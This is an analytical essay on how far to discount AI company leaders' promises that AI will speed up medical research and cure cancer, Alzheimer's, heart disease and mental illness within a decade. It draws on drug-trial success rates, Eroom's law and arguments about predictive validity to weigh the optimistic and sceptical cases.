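# How Much to Discount Promises That AI Will Speed Up Science and Cure Disease

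## What is being promised and what a discount means

The leaders of the largest AI companies say their systems will speed up medical research many times over and end most major diseases within roughly a decade. Nobody can check such a forecast before its date arrives, but investors use it to price shares, and governments weigh it when they decide how fast AI development should go. Both need to judge how much of the promise to believe.

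The best-known recent version of this promise comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. On 10 November 2026 it released a roadshow video, a pitch to investors before a company first sells shares to the public. In the video, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, named cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness and said that these "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade" (Constantin, 2026, *Can AI cure cancer?*). The video runs for about 42 minutes, but that sentence drew most of the attention, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026). Anthropic joined the Nasdaq exchange nine days after the video's release (Singh, 2026, *At Anthropic's $81 Billion Nasdaq Debut, Dario Amodei Spoke About His Father*). A forecast that helps to sell shares invites suspicion, but Amodei had published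 a longer and much more careful version two years before the sale.

### How the wording has changed

In October 2024, Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* described what the world might look like "if everything goes right" with AI. His central guess was that AI could deliver "the next 50-100 years of biological progress in 5-10 years", which he called the "compressed 21st century". The 5 to 10 years start when what he calls powerful AI arrives, not when the essay was published. By his definition, such a system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone on a task for days or weeks, and can direct laboratory equipment and people through a computer. Its owners can run millions of copies of it at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei thought it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. He warned that his list of medical results would "almost certainly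 prove wrong in the details".

He set a separate aim for each disease on that list. He wrote of eliminating most cancer, cutting both deaths and new cases by 95% or more, but expected some rare and difficult cancers to persist. He expected medicine to prevent Alzheimer's but doubted it could undo existing damage. He listed heart disease under "improved treatment". Most mental illness could "probably" be cured, though he thought conditions rooted in brain structure would be harder.

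The roadshow sentence had all four diseases becoming relics of the past and no longer included powerful AI as a condition. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) made the same comparison two days after the video came out. Amodei did say "if we do this right", but those words applied to his next sentence, about an "age of miracles".

The date changed less than it seems. If powerful AI arrives in 2026, Amodei's 5 to 10 years end between 2031 and 2036, which is consistent with "less than a decade" from November 2026. If it arrives in 2030, they end between 2035 and 2040, mostly outside that decade. The date in the video therefore follows from the date in the essay only with the unstated assumption that powerful AI is already here, or very nearly.

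Other company leaders have made similar promises, usually in fewer words. On 21 January 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was at the White House for the launch of Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in AI data centres. When the president asked him what AI would do about cancer and other diseases, Altman replied that "we will see diseases get cured at an unprecedented rate", according to the official transcript, Trump's *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters* (2025). He spoke of "curing this cancer and that one and heart disease" and gave no date. That September he was more tentative but more specific. "Maybe with 10GW of compute, AI can figure out how to cure cancer," he wrote in a blog post that the publication Transformer later quoted. Ten gigawatts is the electrical power the computers would draw, so the condition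 is an amount of hardware.

Demis Hassabis leads Google DeepMind and shared a Nobel Prize for AI that predicts the structure of proteins. In April 2025 an interviewer for the CBS programme *60 Minutes* asked him whether AI could end all disease. "I think that's within reach," he said. "Maybe within the next decade or so, I don't see why not." Business Today (2025) quoted this in full, but its headline, *AI could eradicate all disease in just 10 years*, dropped "maybe" and "or so" and added "just". CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary* stayed closer to his wording, saying the end of disease "could be within reach in the next decade". By February 2026 Fortune (2026) was attributing a 15-year timeline to Hassabis, for the looser aim of "solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else".

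Amodei himself has objected to this kind of talk. On 15 August 2026, less than three months before the roadshow video, he wrote on X that saying AI will cure cancer had become "more a cliché than it is inspiring", and that most people thought it deceptive. He wrote that "actually curing cancer" would work instead. He said the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world", as quoted in *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* (Constantin, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that he also vowed to avoid empty promises until there were real accomplishments to point to.

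Two more versions came in between. *Anthropic CEO阿莫代伊预言：癌症、心脏病等重大疾病或在10年内成为历史* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Amodei wrote in a September essay that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. As reported there, the period starts from the present and no longer from the arrival of powerful AI. Anthropic then filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) quotes the accompanying founders' letter, which describes AI as "potentially curing diseases that have plagued humanity for millennia". That wording and "will be relics of the past" are fifteen days apart.

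The hedges tend to appear in drafted and revised text and to be missing from speech and headlines, although the September essay is an exception. The passage of time alone therefore doesn't explain why they disappear. Refuting the slogan is easy, but it is little evidence against the hedged essay. Most people have heard only the slogan, though, and if they discount it only as much as the essay deserves, they will still believe too much.

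### The parts of a promise, and what it means to discount them

A promise of this kind has four parts. The condition is what has to happen first. The scope is whether the disease will be cured, treated or prevented, and for whom. The size is how much of the disease will go away, or how much progress will be made. The date is when this will happen. The promises differ a good deal in these parts, and several are missing one.

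| Speaker and date | Condition | Scope | Size | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, October 2024 | Powerful AI exists and things go well | Cure, treat or prevent, depending on the disease | 50 to 100 years of progress; perhaps 95% less cancer | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI |
| Altman, January 2025 | "As this technology progresses" | Cure | "An unprecedented rate" | None |
| Hassabis, April 2025 | None | An end to disease | All disease | "Maybe within the next decade or so" |
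| Altman, September 2025 | Perhaps 10 gigawatts of computing | Finding out how to cure | Cancer | None |
| Anthropic's founders, October 2026 | None | "Potentially curing" | Cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease, rare genetic diseases and the major infectious diseases | None |
| Amodei, November 2026 | None in the same sentence | "Relics of the past" | Four groups of disease, entire | "Less than a decade" |

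A promise without a date is safer for the person who makes it and less useful to everyone else, because no one can ever show that it has failed. Altman's White House answer gives no date. The roadshow sentence can at least be tested in November 2036.

A discount here is the gap between what someone promises and what it is reasonable to expect. It can apply to the probability of the result, its size or its date. This differs from the discount rate in economics, which gives future benefits less weight because they come later. Two people can both discount the promises and still disagree widely, because one doubts that powerful AI is coming and the other doubts that it would help much with Alzheimer's.

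Probability is the simplest place to start. Suppose that someone sees a 50% chance that powerful AI arrives soon enough, and a 20% chance that, if it does, the promised result follows on time. The chance of both is

0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or 10%.

These numbers are only an illustration. A full calculation would add the chance that the result comes about without powerful AI, but for a goal such as ending most cancer within ten years, that chance is close to zero. The speaker said "will", which implies a probability near 100%, so an expectation of 10% is a very heavy discount. But neither judgment behind it is extreme. A person can reach 10% by thinking that powerful AI is as likely as not, and that it would then have a one-in-five chance of achieving something unprecedented in medicine.

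Evidence about AI and evidence about medicine affect different factors in this multiplication. Suppose AI systems improve so fast that the same person becomes certain of the condition. The 50% rises to 100%, and the answer rises from 10% to 20%. It cannot go higher, however good the systems get at mathematics or programming, unless the person also changes their mind about the second number, which concerns cells, patients and hospitals. Many arguments about these promises go wrong by confusing the two kinds of evidence.

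Discounting the size of a promise takes a different calculation, and cancer is a convenient example because Amodei gives a rate. He notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for some decades. At that pace, they would fall by about 18% in ten years. A tenfold speed-up would fit a hundred years of such progress into the decade and cut the death rate by about 87%, while a threefold speed-up would cut it by about 45%. Someone who expects the threefold speed-up has discounted the promise severely but still expects a better decade than oncology has ever had. The 95% reduction that Amodei mentions would take nearly 150 years at the present pace, longer than the hundred years a tenfold speed-up provides, so he must be counting on discoveries that break the trend as well as faster progress along it. The calculation is crude because death rates also fall for reasons other than cures,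 such as people quitting smoking or screening that finds tumours early.

Scope is the part of a promise that listeners most easily overlook. Curing a disease means removing it, so that the patient no longer needs care for it. Treating it may mean only that the patient lives longer or suffers less. Modern HIV drugs, for example, suppress the virus for decades but leave it in the body. Preventing a disease helps people who don't yet have it. If researchers found a perfect way to prevent Alzheimer's in 2035, people who already had it would be no better off, and the disease would remain common until they died. All three would be major achievements, but most people take "cure" to mean only the first.

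Promises also differ in whom they cover, and one about what scientists will discover can come true decades before one about what patients will receive. In a February 2026 interview summarised by Founderboat (2026), Amodei distinguished the day when a capable AI first exists from the day when everyone is free of a disease. "We've had a polio vaccine for 50 years," he said, and the world is still trying to eradicate polio.

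Finally, readers can discount a promise's date separately from its outcome. Someone might consistently give most cancer a 10% chance of being gone by 2036 and a 60% chance by 2070. That person doubts the promised date but expects progress in the promised direction, a position with serious defenders.

### How a drug gets from an idea to a patient

Most of the promised cures would be drugs, vaccines or cell therapies, and nearly all of these have to go through the same steps. Researchers first choose a target, the molecule in the body that the drug should act on. They then find or design a substance that acts on the target, and test it in cells and animals to see whether it has the intended effect and whether it is poisonous. If the results look good, they ask a regulator for permission to try it in people.

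Drug trials in people have three stages. In Phase I, doctors give the drug to a small group, mainly to learn whether it is safe and what dose people can tolerate. In Phase II, they give it to patients with the disease and look for the first evidence of benefit. In Phase III, they try to confirm the benefit in a large group of patients, usually divided at random between the new drug and a placebo or the existing treatment. They follow these patients long enough to detect a difference. The company then submits its results to the regulator, which decides whether to approve the drug for sale.

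The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade group, and two research partners measured how often drugs get through this process in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021). They followed nearly 10,000 programmes, each testing one drug for one disease. About 52% of those in Phase I went on to Phase II, 29% of those in Phase II went on to Phase III, 58% of those in Phase III reached the regulator, and regulators approved 91% of what they received. Multiplied together, these rates mean that 7.9% of programmes entering Phase I won approval. That figure excludes the many ideas that never reached human trials.

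Most promising drugs fail in Phase II because it is the first test of whether they help patients. Until then, researchers rely on tests in cells and animals, which are often poor predictors of what happens in patients. Even if AI doubled the share of drugs that pass Phase II, only about 16% of programmes would reach approval if nothing else changed.

Drug programmes in all four disease groups in the roadshow video reach approval less often than average. In the same study, 7.3% of psychiatry programmes went from Phase I to approval, compared with 5.9% in neurology, 5.3% in cancer and 4.8% in diseases of the heart and circulation. An approved drug is also not necessarily a cure, and Amodei acknowledges in his essay that the average cancer drug lengthens survival by a few months.

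The trade group put the average time from the start of Phase I to approval at 10.5 years, not counting the laboratory work that comes first. Hassabis gave a similar figure in his CBS interview, "10 years and billions of dollars to design just one drug", and suggested that AI might cut this to months or even weeks. Ten years is roughly how long the trials take, whereas months or weeks is a plausible goal for designing the molecule, which happens before the trials. At the White House in January 2025, Larry Ellison, the chairman of the software company Oracle, described a cancer vaccine, tailored to one patient, that robots could make in about 48 hours. That is the time needed to manufacture a dose, and it also leaves out the years doctors would need to find out whether the vaccine works.

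At the average pace, a drug that enters Phase I in December 2026 would be approved in mid-2037, some months after the roadshow video's ten-year deadline. To meet that deadline, either the decisive drugs must already be in trials or trials must become much shorter. Amodei believes they can, because a drug that works very well is quicker to test. Karl Lauterbach, Germany's former health minister, has called the ten-year date impossible.

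## The case for a small discount

People who take the promises nearly at face value, such as Amodei, accept that drug trials take about ten years today. Amodei also accepts that cells take time to grow and that the body is very hard to understand. He argues that a capable enough AI would multiply the number of important discoveries, and that better discoveries would shorten the trials. Someone who agrees with his whole argument has little reason to discount the promises, except for the chance that powerful AI comes late or goes badly wrong.

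### What intelligence can speed up

Amodei starts by rejecting two extreme views. The first is that a superhuman AI would solve every problem within days. He answers that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust", because people still have to build hardware and wait for experiments. The opposite view is that a lack of data and slow institutions already limit progress so much that better thinking would add very little. He finds this just as implausible, though he says careful thinkers have raised it.

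Amodei looks for a position in between by borrowing the idea of marginal returns from economics, which is how much extra output one more unit of something brings while everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring pilots. Amodei applies the idea to intelligence, asking how much faster a task would go if researchers were far smarter and far more numerous, and what they would run short of.

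He lists five limits. Processes in the outside world take time, and many experiments cannot begin until an earlier one has finished. Data may be missing. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Some systems are so chaotic that even a huge increase in computing power would extend a forecast only slightly. Laws, ethics and habits restrict what people will allow. Finally, the laws of physics make some things impossible. In biology, he puts most weight on slow experiments, poor data and complexity, with human rules becoming important once trials begin.

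Most of these limits can loosen with time. Researchers can't shorten a months-long animal experiment this year, but over several years they might learn to get the same answer from cells in a dish, or persuade a government to simplify its rules for trials. Amodei therefore expects AI to run into bottlenecks at first and then gradually find ways around them. This is hard to check because he doesn't estimate how long each bottleneck would take to get around, and he allows only five to ten years for all of them.

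Some readers found Amodei's essay too cautious. They expect AI to far surpass the best human scientists, and they doubt that many bottlenecks would remain if it did. Amodei also expects AI to help build better AI, but he thinks the benefits would taper off as the remaining limits depend less on intelligence. His caution seems right for medicine. However capable the AI, doctors must wait five years to learn whether patients survive that long, unless an earlier measurement reliably predicts it.

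### Ten times as many discoveries

Many biologists have long been sceptical of AI because they see it as a way to analyse data, and analysis cannot make up for bad data. Amodei replies that he has in mind a "virtual biologist" that does all of a biologist's work, not just the analysis. It would choose questions, invent new ways of measuring things, design experiments, and direct robots or human assistants to run them, as the head of a laboratory directs graduate students.

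Simple versions of this already exist. OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026), a policy paper from April, describes how Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory that makes proteins outside living cells. The model proposed reaction conditions, the laboratory tested them, and the model used the results to plan the next round. Over six rounds, they tested more than 36,000 conditions and cut the cost of making protein by 40%. The task suited the method because cost is easy to measure and each round gave a clear result, which is true of few questions about Alzheimer's.

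Amodei then estimates that biology produces about one major discovery a year, and that these discoveries drive more than half of its progress. Most are tools for seeing or changing living things precisely. His examples include gene sequencing, new kinds of microscope, mRNA vaccines, the gene-editing method CRISPR, and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors remove a patient's immune cells and reprogram them to attack a cancer. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. That would mean ten a year, or 50 to 100 in five to ten years.

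The estimate of "more than half" matters here. Suppose that major discoveries account for exactly half of progress and come ten times as fast, while everything else continues at its old pace. The overall speed-up is then

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5.

Ten years at that rate would bring 55 years of progress, which is near the bottom of Amodei's range, and five years would bring less than 28. Getting a hundred years of progress in ten would require nearly everything else in biology to speed up too. Amodei expects this because he thinks the rest of biology and medicine mostly follows from the major discoveries.

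His evidence for the tenfold increase is suggestive, but each piece has another explanation. He points out that a tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often more than once, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. But successful scientists also attract more money and better students. He notes that many breakthroughs began as cheap projects that few people believed in, but most of the cheap projects that failed are forgotten, so nobody knows what share succeed. He adds that scientists often neglect good ideas for years, as they did with mRNA vaccines. In such cases someone already had the idea but lacked support. AI could still help by making unpopular ideas cheap to test.

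### What the CRISPR example supports

Amodei's best example is CRISPR, which scientists adapted from an immune system in bacteria. He writes that biologists had known about that system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. If so, a cleverer reader of the same evidence might have given medicine the tool a generation earlier.

The history is less favourable than that. In the 1980s biologists saw an odd repeating pattern in bacterial DNA and did not know what it was for. In 2005 several groups noticed that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses. They could see the match only because other scientists had by then sequenced enough viruses. In 2007 an experiment confirmed that the system protects bacteria from infection, and in 2012 Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier showed how to make it cut DNA at a chosen place. Turning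 the immune system into a tool, once biologists understood it, therefore took closer to five years than to 25. A brilliant AI in 1990 would have lacked the viral sequences, and reading DNA was then slow and expensive.

Anthropic has since tried to repeat the feat. In spring 2026 it set up a biology group to find out whether general AI models could speed up such discoveries. The group's first result came in September, when Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reported that Claude, with only high-level direction from scientists, had found a previously unknown enzyme system associated with an array of repeats in DNA. The researchers had about 950 AI agents search a huge DNA database, according to Bassi (2026) in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*. Nobody at the company knows what the system does. By October the finding was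 also in dispute, as Hunt (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

Anthropic is at the stage CRISPR research reached in the 1980s, when someone noticed a strange repeat. Getting there within months is real evidence that AI can search for oddities on a scale no human team could match. It is not yet evidence about the longer job of working out what an oddity does and making something useful from it. The company was already looking ahead to that job in its stock-market filing, which Turner quotes as describing a molecular machine that "might have the potential" to become a new biotechnology tool, "perhaps for gene editing".

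### Why ten times and not a hundred

Amodei believes that many major discoveries, perhaps most, are independent of one another, so researchers could pursue them all at once. How much AI can speed up science depends heavily on whether he is right. Suppose a century of progress consists of 100 major discoveries. If none of them needs any other, a large enough workforce could start on all 100 at once. But if they fall into ten generations, each of which needs the tools of the one before and takes at least two years of laboratory work, that progress would take at least 20 years, however many AI systems work on it. With five such generations, it would take at least ten years.

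These numbers are made up, and nobody has measured the real ones. Amodei's own examples include both independent and dependent advances. mRNA vaccines and new microscopes have little to do with each other, so different teams could have developed them at the same time. But CRISPR depended on gene sequencing twice, first to work out what the bacterial system was for and later to identify which gene doctors should edit.

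Amodei admits that some discoveries have to wait for others, which is one reason he expects a tenfold speed-up and not a hundredfold one. To fit a hundred years of progress into one year, too many animal experiments and new instruments would have to work the first time. Yet he is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years. The two views are consistent, because more AI can greatly increase the number of projects under way without shortening any of them below some minimum time. That minimum limits how soon patients can get a cure. If a cure takes at least twelve years from idea to approval, starting a million projects at once will produce no cures in ten years.

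### From discoveries to cures

CRISPR also shows how long the later steps can take. Regulators approved the first CRISPR therapy, for sickle cell disease, in late 2023, about eleven years after the 2012 demonstration. If one accepts Amodei's figure of 25 years for the earlier delay, the whole process took about 36 years. Had AI eliminated that delay, the process would still have taken eleven years, a little over three times faster, whereas a tenfold speed-up would have required finishing in under four years.

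The later steps can take less time once a tool is established. OpenAI cites a team that in early 2025 developed a CRISPR therapy for one infant in six months. This fits Amodei's view that one good tool makes many later treatments quicker to develop. But unlike a treatment for a single child, a cure for heart disease would need a trial large enough to show that it works in thousands of people.

Amodei's answer on trials is that much of their slowness comes from testing drugs that barely work. The statistics support him. According to a common rule of thumb, a trial that compares two equal groups needs about

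n = 16 / d²

patients in each group, where d is the drug's average benefit divided by the normal spread between patients (their standard deviation). A weak drug with d = 0.2 needs 400 patients per group. A drug four times as effective, with d = 0.8, needs only 25. Regulators also move faster when a benefit is obvious, and Amodei thinks that a really good drug could get through the whole process in about a year.

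However, the formula gives the number of patients, not how long doctors have to follow them. To test whether a drug prevents Alzheimer's in healthy 60-year-olds, researchers have to wait until some of the untreated ones fall ill, no matter how good the drug is. The argument also assumes that AI will find drugs with large effects, which is the hardest part of the promise. Amodei expects such drugs because he thinks better tools will reveal what causes each disease, and better tests in cells and animals will weed out failures before they reach patients.

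He makes the same argument for mental illness and adds that neuroscientists can learn from artificial neural networks, which are much easier to experiment on than living brains. He mentions a mechanism that researchers found first in AI systems and later in mice. But his forecast that most mental illness can be cured relies on AI compressing a century of research, so it also assumes that human scientists would have found the cures within that century without AI. He can cite decades of falling death rates for cancer, but he offers no such trend for depression or schizophrenia, and he says that he is not an expert in psychiatric disease.

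The strongest general evidence against assuming that discoveries will lead to cures appears in OpenAI's own paper. Since 1950, the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research has fallen about 80-fold. This happened even though, over the same period, DNA sequencing improved a billion-fold and chemists became 800 times better at producing large collections of molecules to test.

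### A tool for every step

Optimists reply that AI is more general than earlier tools, and this claim is what most separates the present from earlier waves of enthusiasm. A sequencing machine can only read DNA. It made that step cheap but left every other step as slow as before, so work piled up there. A general AI agent could help choose the target, design the molecule, plan its manufacture, organise the trial and write the application to the regulator. If one step held up the others, the same agent could work on it. If this is right, the poor record of earlier tools is a weak guide to what AI will do.

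In its paper, OpenAI blames part of the slowdown on specialisation, which has gone so far that scientists can't judge the reasoning in neighbouring fields. An AI trained on all the fields could translate between them. OpenAI says that about 200,000 people a week use ChatGPT for advanced work in the life sciences, and that about three-quarters of them use it to find and compare published research. That fits the theory, but reading research is a fairly small part of developing a drug.

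Hassabis's case starts from a narrower success. AlphaFold, a system built by his company DeepMind, cut the wait for a protein's structure from months to minutes. Many drugs work by fitting onto a protein, so a system that can predict the protein's shape should also help to design the drug, and a DeepMind spin-off called Isomorphic Labs is trying to do that. This reasoning is sound for designing molecules but much weaker for curing diseases, because a molecule can fit its target perfectly and still not help the patient if the target was the wrong one. AlphaFold is also a specialised tool, so it is closer to the sequencing machine than to the general agent.

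Anthropic makes the broadest claim. In a letter in its October filing, quoted by Turner, the founders say they expect AI to "profoundly accelerate the rate of progress in biology and medicine". According to the prospectus, as reported in pharmaphorum's *Anthropic sets out its biopharma ambitions in IPO doc* (2026), Anthropic is building agents to "support scientists at each stage" of discovering and developing drugs, and nine of the ten largest drug companies already use Claude.

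The day after the filing, Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) described work with six outside organisations. 龙, in *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, gives many of the results:

- For Divergence Labs, which is developing a drug for food allergies, Claude produced about 35,000 antibody designs in roughly a month. In early tests, 20 could strip the molecule that triggers allergic reactions from immune cells, and three of those did it better than the existing standard drug.
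- For Enveda, it drafted a regulatory document in four hours. People usually need about three months for similar work.
- For Bristol Myers Squibb, it analysed plans for clinical trials and estimated their chances of success.

According to Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026), the company also used a general AI model to make more than 30 specialised models of biological molecules run about four times as fast on average, in just under four weeks. Amodei had suggested something similar in a footnote two years earlier.

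All this is good evidence that one system can do useful work at many steps, which no sequencing machine could. It doesn't show how much time the system saves overall. Even if Enveda's drug reached patients three months sooner because of that document, this would be only about 2% of the 10.5 years that trials and approval take on average. And if the company was waiting for laboratory results anyway, the quick draft may have saved no time.

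Anthropic's own drug programme is a useful case because the company has strong reasons to move fast. It bought Mithril Medicine, a one-man business working on rare childhood muscular dystrophies. 龙 reports that the founder, with Claude's help, had coordinated 11 outside laboratories and taken a treatment from an idea to tests in mice in less than 18 months. That is impressive for one person. But Anthropic does not expect to be ready for a human trial before late 2028, and a drug that entered trials then and moved at the average pace would be approved in 2039. Treatments for rare diseases can go faster, partly because their trials are small.

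OpenAI cites an estimate that AI could shorten the clinical phase by more than 20%. A 20% cut would reduce it from 10.5 years to about 8.4, while a tenfold speed-up would reduce it to about one. The estimate covers tools like today's, and powerful AI might do far better, but nobody has yet demonstrated most of the further reduction from 8.4 years to one. OpenAI itself warns that the gains from AI "will stall" if the United States cannot physically test what the models produce.

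### Which experiments would have to change

The most constructive reply to Amodei is *Levers for Biological Progress* (2024), by the biology writer Niko McCarty. McCarty calls the compressed century an inspiring vision and asks which experiments would have to become faster or cheaper to make it possible. He looks only at cells, where one might expect progress to be easiest, and leaves out animals and clinical trials.

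Even there, biologists can predict very little. McCarty says that nobody really knows, without trying it, whether the common bacterium E. coli will make a working protein when given a gene from a small plant. An AI needs better data about cells to make such predictions, and biologists need better experiments to get that data. AI may help with those experiments, so he compares the problem to the chicken and the egg.

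This also matters for whether discoveries are independent of one another. Amodei thinks someone clever enough could make hundreds of them by connecting what biologists already know. McCarty thinks new tools ultimately come from a deeper understanding of how cells work. If he is right, many separate projects may depend on the same missing knowledge, and running them all at once would help much less. Anthropic's enzyme gives some support to both views, because Claude found it in existing data but only experiments can show what it does.

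McCarty's proposals are specific enough to compare with a tenfold speed-up.

| Task | Situation in 2024 | Improvement McCarty discusses |
|---|---|---|
| Copying DNA and putting it into cells | Up to a week | Faster-growing bacteria, or no living cells at all, to save a day or two |
| Making DNA to order | About 10 cents per letter, with no fall since 2020 | Another hundredfold fall in price |
| Mapping every connection in a mouse's brain | An estimated $10 billion and 17 years | Less than $100 million, the aim of the research group E11 Bio |
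| Measuring the molecules in a cell | Mostly snapshots of one moment | Methods that follow a living cell over time |

The possible savings in money are much larger than the savings in time. A hundredfold fall in the price of DNA would let laboratories run many more experiments, but cutting each one from seven days to five makes it only 1.4 times as fast. This fits Amodei's distinction between running more projects and finishing each one sooner, and it suggests that AI will increase the number of projects much more easily than it will speed up each one.

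Laboratory work also goes wrong in ways that are hard to detect through a computer. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, who runs the AI research organisation FutureHouse, on a project that kept failing. Rodriques's laboratory took six months to trace the cause to a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket. A robot would have had to detect an oily film on the liquid. A virtual biologist could have a human assistant check the liquid, but only if it had a reason to.

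McCarty expects AI to help with these bottlenecks but does not think it is needed to solve them. He also doubts that the biggest problems are technical. Scientists developed a rice that survives two weeks of flooding, but when the seeds first reached South Asia, many farmers could not get them because other farmers refused to trade with people of certain castes. Amodei is more hopeful about medicine because he thinks new treatments generally reach people once they exist.

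## The case for a large discount

Most of the people who expect far less than Amodei agree with him that AI will keep improving, and several of them run companies that already use it. They disagree with him about what data it would have. If nobody has measured what goes wrong in the brain of someone with Alzheimer's, even a brilliant AI that has read every paper and database will not find the cause in them. Someone who believes this can expect AI to speed up parts of drug research and still discount the promised cures heavily.

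### Sixty years of better tools

The sceptics' main historical evidence is that the number of new drugs per research dollar fell 80-fold between 1950 and 2010, a figure OpenAI's paper also cites. At that rate, the number halved every nine or ten years. Jack Scannell, a drug-industry analyst, and three colleagues described the decline in 2012 and called it Eroom's law. "Eroom" is "Moore" spelled backwards, after Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years.

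Scannell's group gave four explanations, none of which was bad science. A new drug has to improve on all the older ones, many of which are now cheap. Regulators had become more cautious, and companies had got used to solving problems by spending more. The fourth explanation, which bears most directly on AI, was that the industry had overestimated what it would gain by enormously speeding up one part of the work, the search for molecules that act on a chosen target.

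That search changed in the 1990s with high-throughput screening, in which robots test hundreds of thousands of molecules against a single protein. Chemists had previously tested a few at a time, often in animals. Genomics, the large-scale reading of DNA, then gave researchers a nearly complete list of human genes, and so of the proteins a drug might act on. In 2001 a writer in *Trends in Biotechnology* predicted that the number of drug targets would grow at least tenfold. Bender (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*, quoted that forecast in a lecture on what he called the third wave of computers in drug discovery, following waves in the 1980s and around 2000.

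Both advances were real, but neither by itself showed which proteins mattered in a disease. Scannell has also argued that researchers used up their best tests early. An antibiotic can be tested in a dish on the same bacterium that makes the patient ill, so the result is a good guide to how the drug will work in the patient. Where such tests existed, companies found good drugs and moved on. Even as their tools improved, they were left with harder problems, such as Alzheimer's, for which the laboratory tests are poor.

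In *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), Michael Ringel, Scannell and two colleagues later reported that output per dollar had stopped falling around 2010 and begun to rise, though it had recovered only a small part of what had been lost over sixty years. They suggested several reasons, including better evidence for choosing targets, more work on rare diseases and more flexible regulators. If better evidence caused most of the recovery, the sceptics are right about what drug research lacks. But much of that evidence came from human genetics, so genomics may have proved useful, but later than its promoters expected. However, Shaywitz (2026), in *AI in Drug R&D*, still saw no obvious rise in the industry's overall productivity to match its technical advances.

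### Why a better test beats a bigger search

Those advances left out what Scannell calls predictive validity, which is how well a result in the laboratory or in animals predicts what will happen in patients. A small example shows why it matters so much. Suppose one candidate drug in 100 would work in patients, and a company can afford to try 20 candidates in people. It first runs all its candidates through a weak laboratory test, which passes 60% of the drugs that would work and 30% of those that would not. The company could use AI to produce ten times as many candidates, or it could keep the number the same and find a better test that still passes 60% of the working drugs but only 3% of the useless ones.

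| | Weak test, 1,000 candidates | Weak test, 10,000 candidates | Better test, 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drugs that pass | 6 | 60 | 6 |
| Useless drugs that pass | 297 | 2,970 | About 30 |
| Share of passing drugs that work | 2% | 2% | 17% |
| Expected successes in 20 human trials | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.4 |

The tenfold search doesn't increase the number of successes, because the company still chooses the drugs for its 20 trials from candidates of which only 2% work. The better test gives it more than eight times as many successes.

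The example is a little unfair to the bigger search. Real tests usually give a score, so a company can pick the candidates that did best, and the best of 10,000 will score higher than the best of 1,000. If scores and true benefits both follow a bell curve, the expected benefit of the top-scoring candidate is

benefit = r × m,

where r is the correlation between the score and the benefit to patients, and m is how far the best of all the scores typically lies above the average, in standard deviations. For 1,000 candidates m is about 3.24, and for 10,000 it is about 3.85. With a weak test (r = 0.3), screening ten times as many candidates therefore raises the expected benefit from 0.97 to 1.16. Doubling r to 0.6 raises it to 1.94 with only 1,000 candidates. To get the same result from the weak test, the company would have to screen roughly ten billion.

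Scannell and Jim Bosley studied a fuller version of this problem in 2016. They found that a 0.1 change in the correlation could matter as much as a tenfold or even hundredfold change in how many candidates researchers can screen. In the formula above, raising r from 0.3 to 0.4 likewise helps about as much as screening 100 times as many candidates.

Sceptics give the same reply to the argument that AI is a more general tool than a sequencing machine. An agent that can help at every step will still choose the wrong drugs if it relies only on a test that predicts badly. Pearlman (2026), in *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, compares Phase II to a slow toll booth, where a Ferrari waits as long as an old Toyota. He reports that Bruce Booth, a biotech investor who calls himself a believer in AI, expects a "drug abundance" that will make the industry's productivity problem worse. That could happen if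 companies pay for many more human trials and the success rate stays the same.

The conclusion depends on AI increasing the number of candidates much more than it improves the tests. Amodei expects it to do both, so he and Scannell agree that the tests have to improve but disagree about whether more intelligence would be enough to improve them.

### A molecule that binds and a drug that works

In August 2026, *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* published an assessment by Bender, Scannell, Shaywitz and others of AI's record so far. The article, *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, distinguishes finding a ligand, a molecule that binds to a target, from finding a drug. A drug must also reach the right tissue in a sufficient amount, leave other proteins mostly alone, be safe enough to take and help the patient. Public databases list more than a million ligands with known biological activity,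 while the number of drugs on the market is in the thousands. An AI that added another million ligands would be a technical success but might increase the number of drugs very little.

Bender's group also modelled the effects of equal gains in speed, cost and the chance of success across drug development. According to Shaywitz, the largest benefit came from more success in the clinic, especially around Phase II. The trade group's success rates give a rough idea of why. Raising the pass rate by ten percentage points would yield 19% more approvals from the same programmes if the gain came in Phase I, 17% more if it came in Phase III, and 34% more if it came in Phase II, where the pass rate is lowest.

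Most AI work has gone into the much earlier search for ligands. That is understandable because researchers have plenty of data there and get a clear answer quickly. Shaywitz compares this focus to looking for lost keys under the streetlight.

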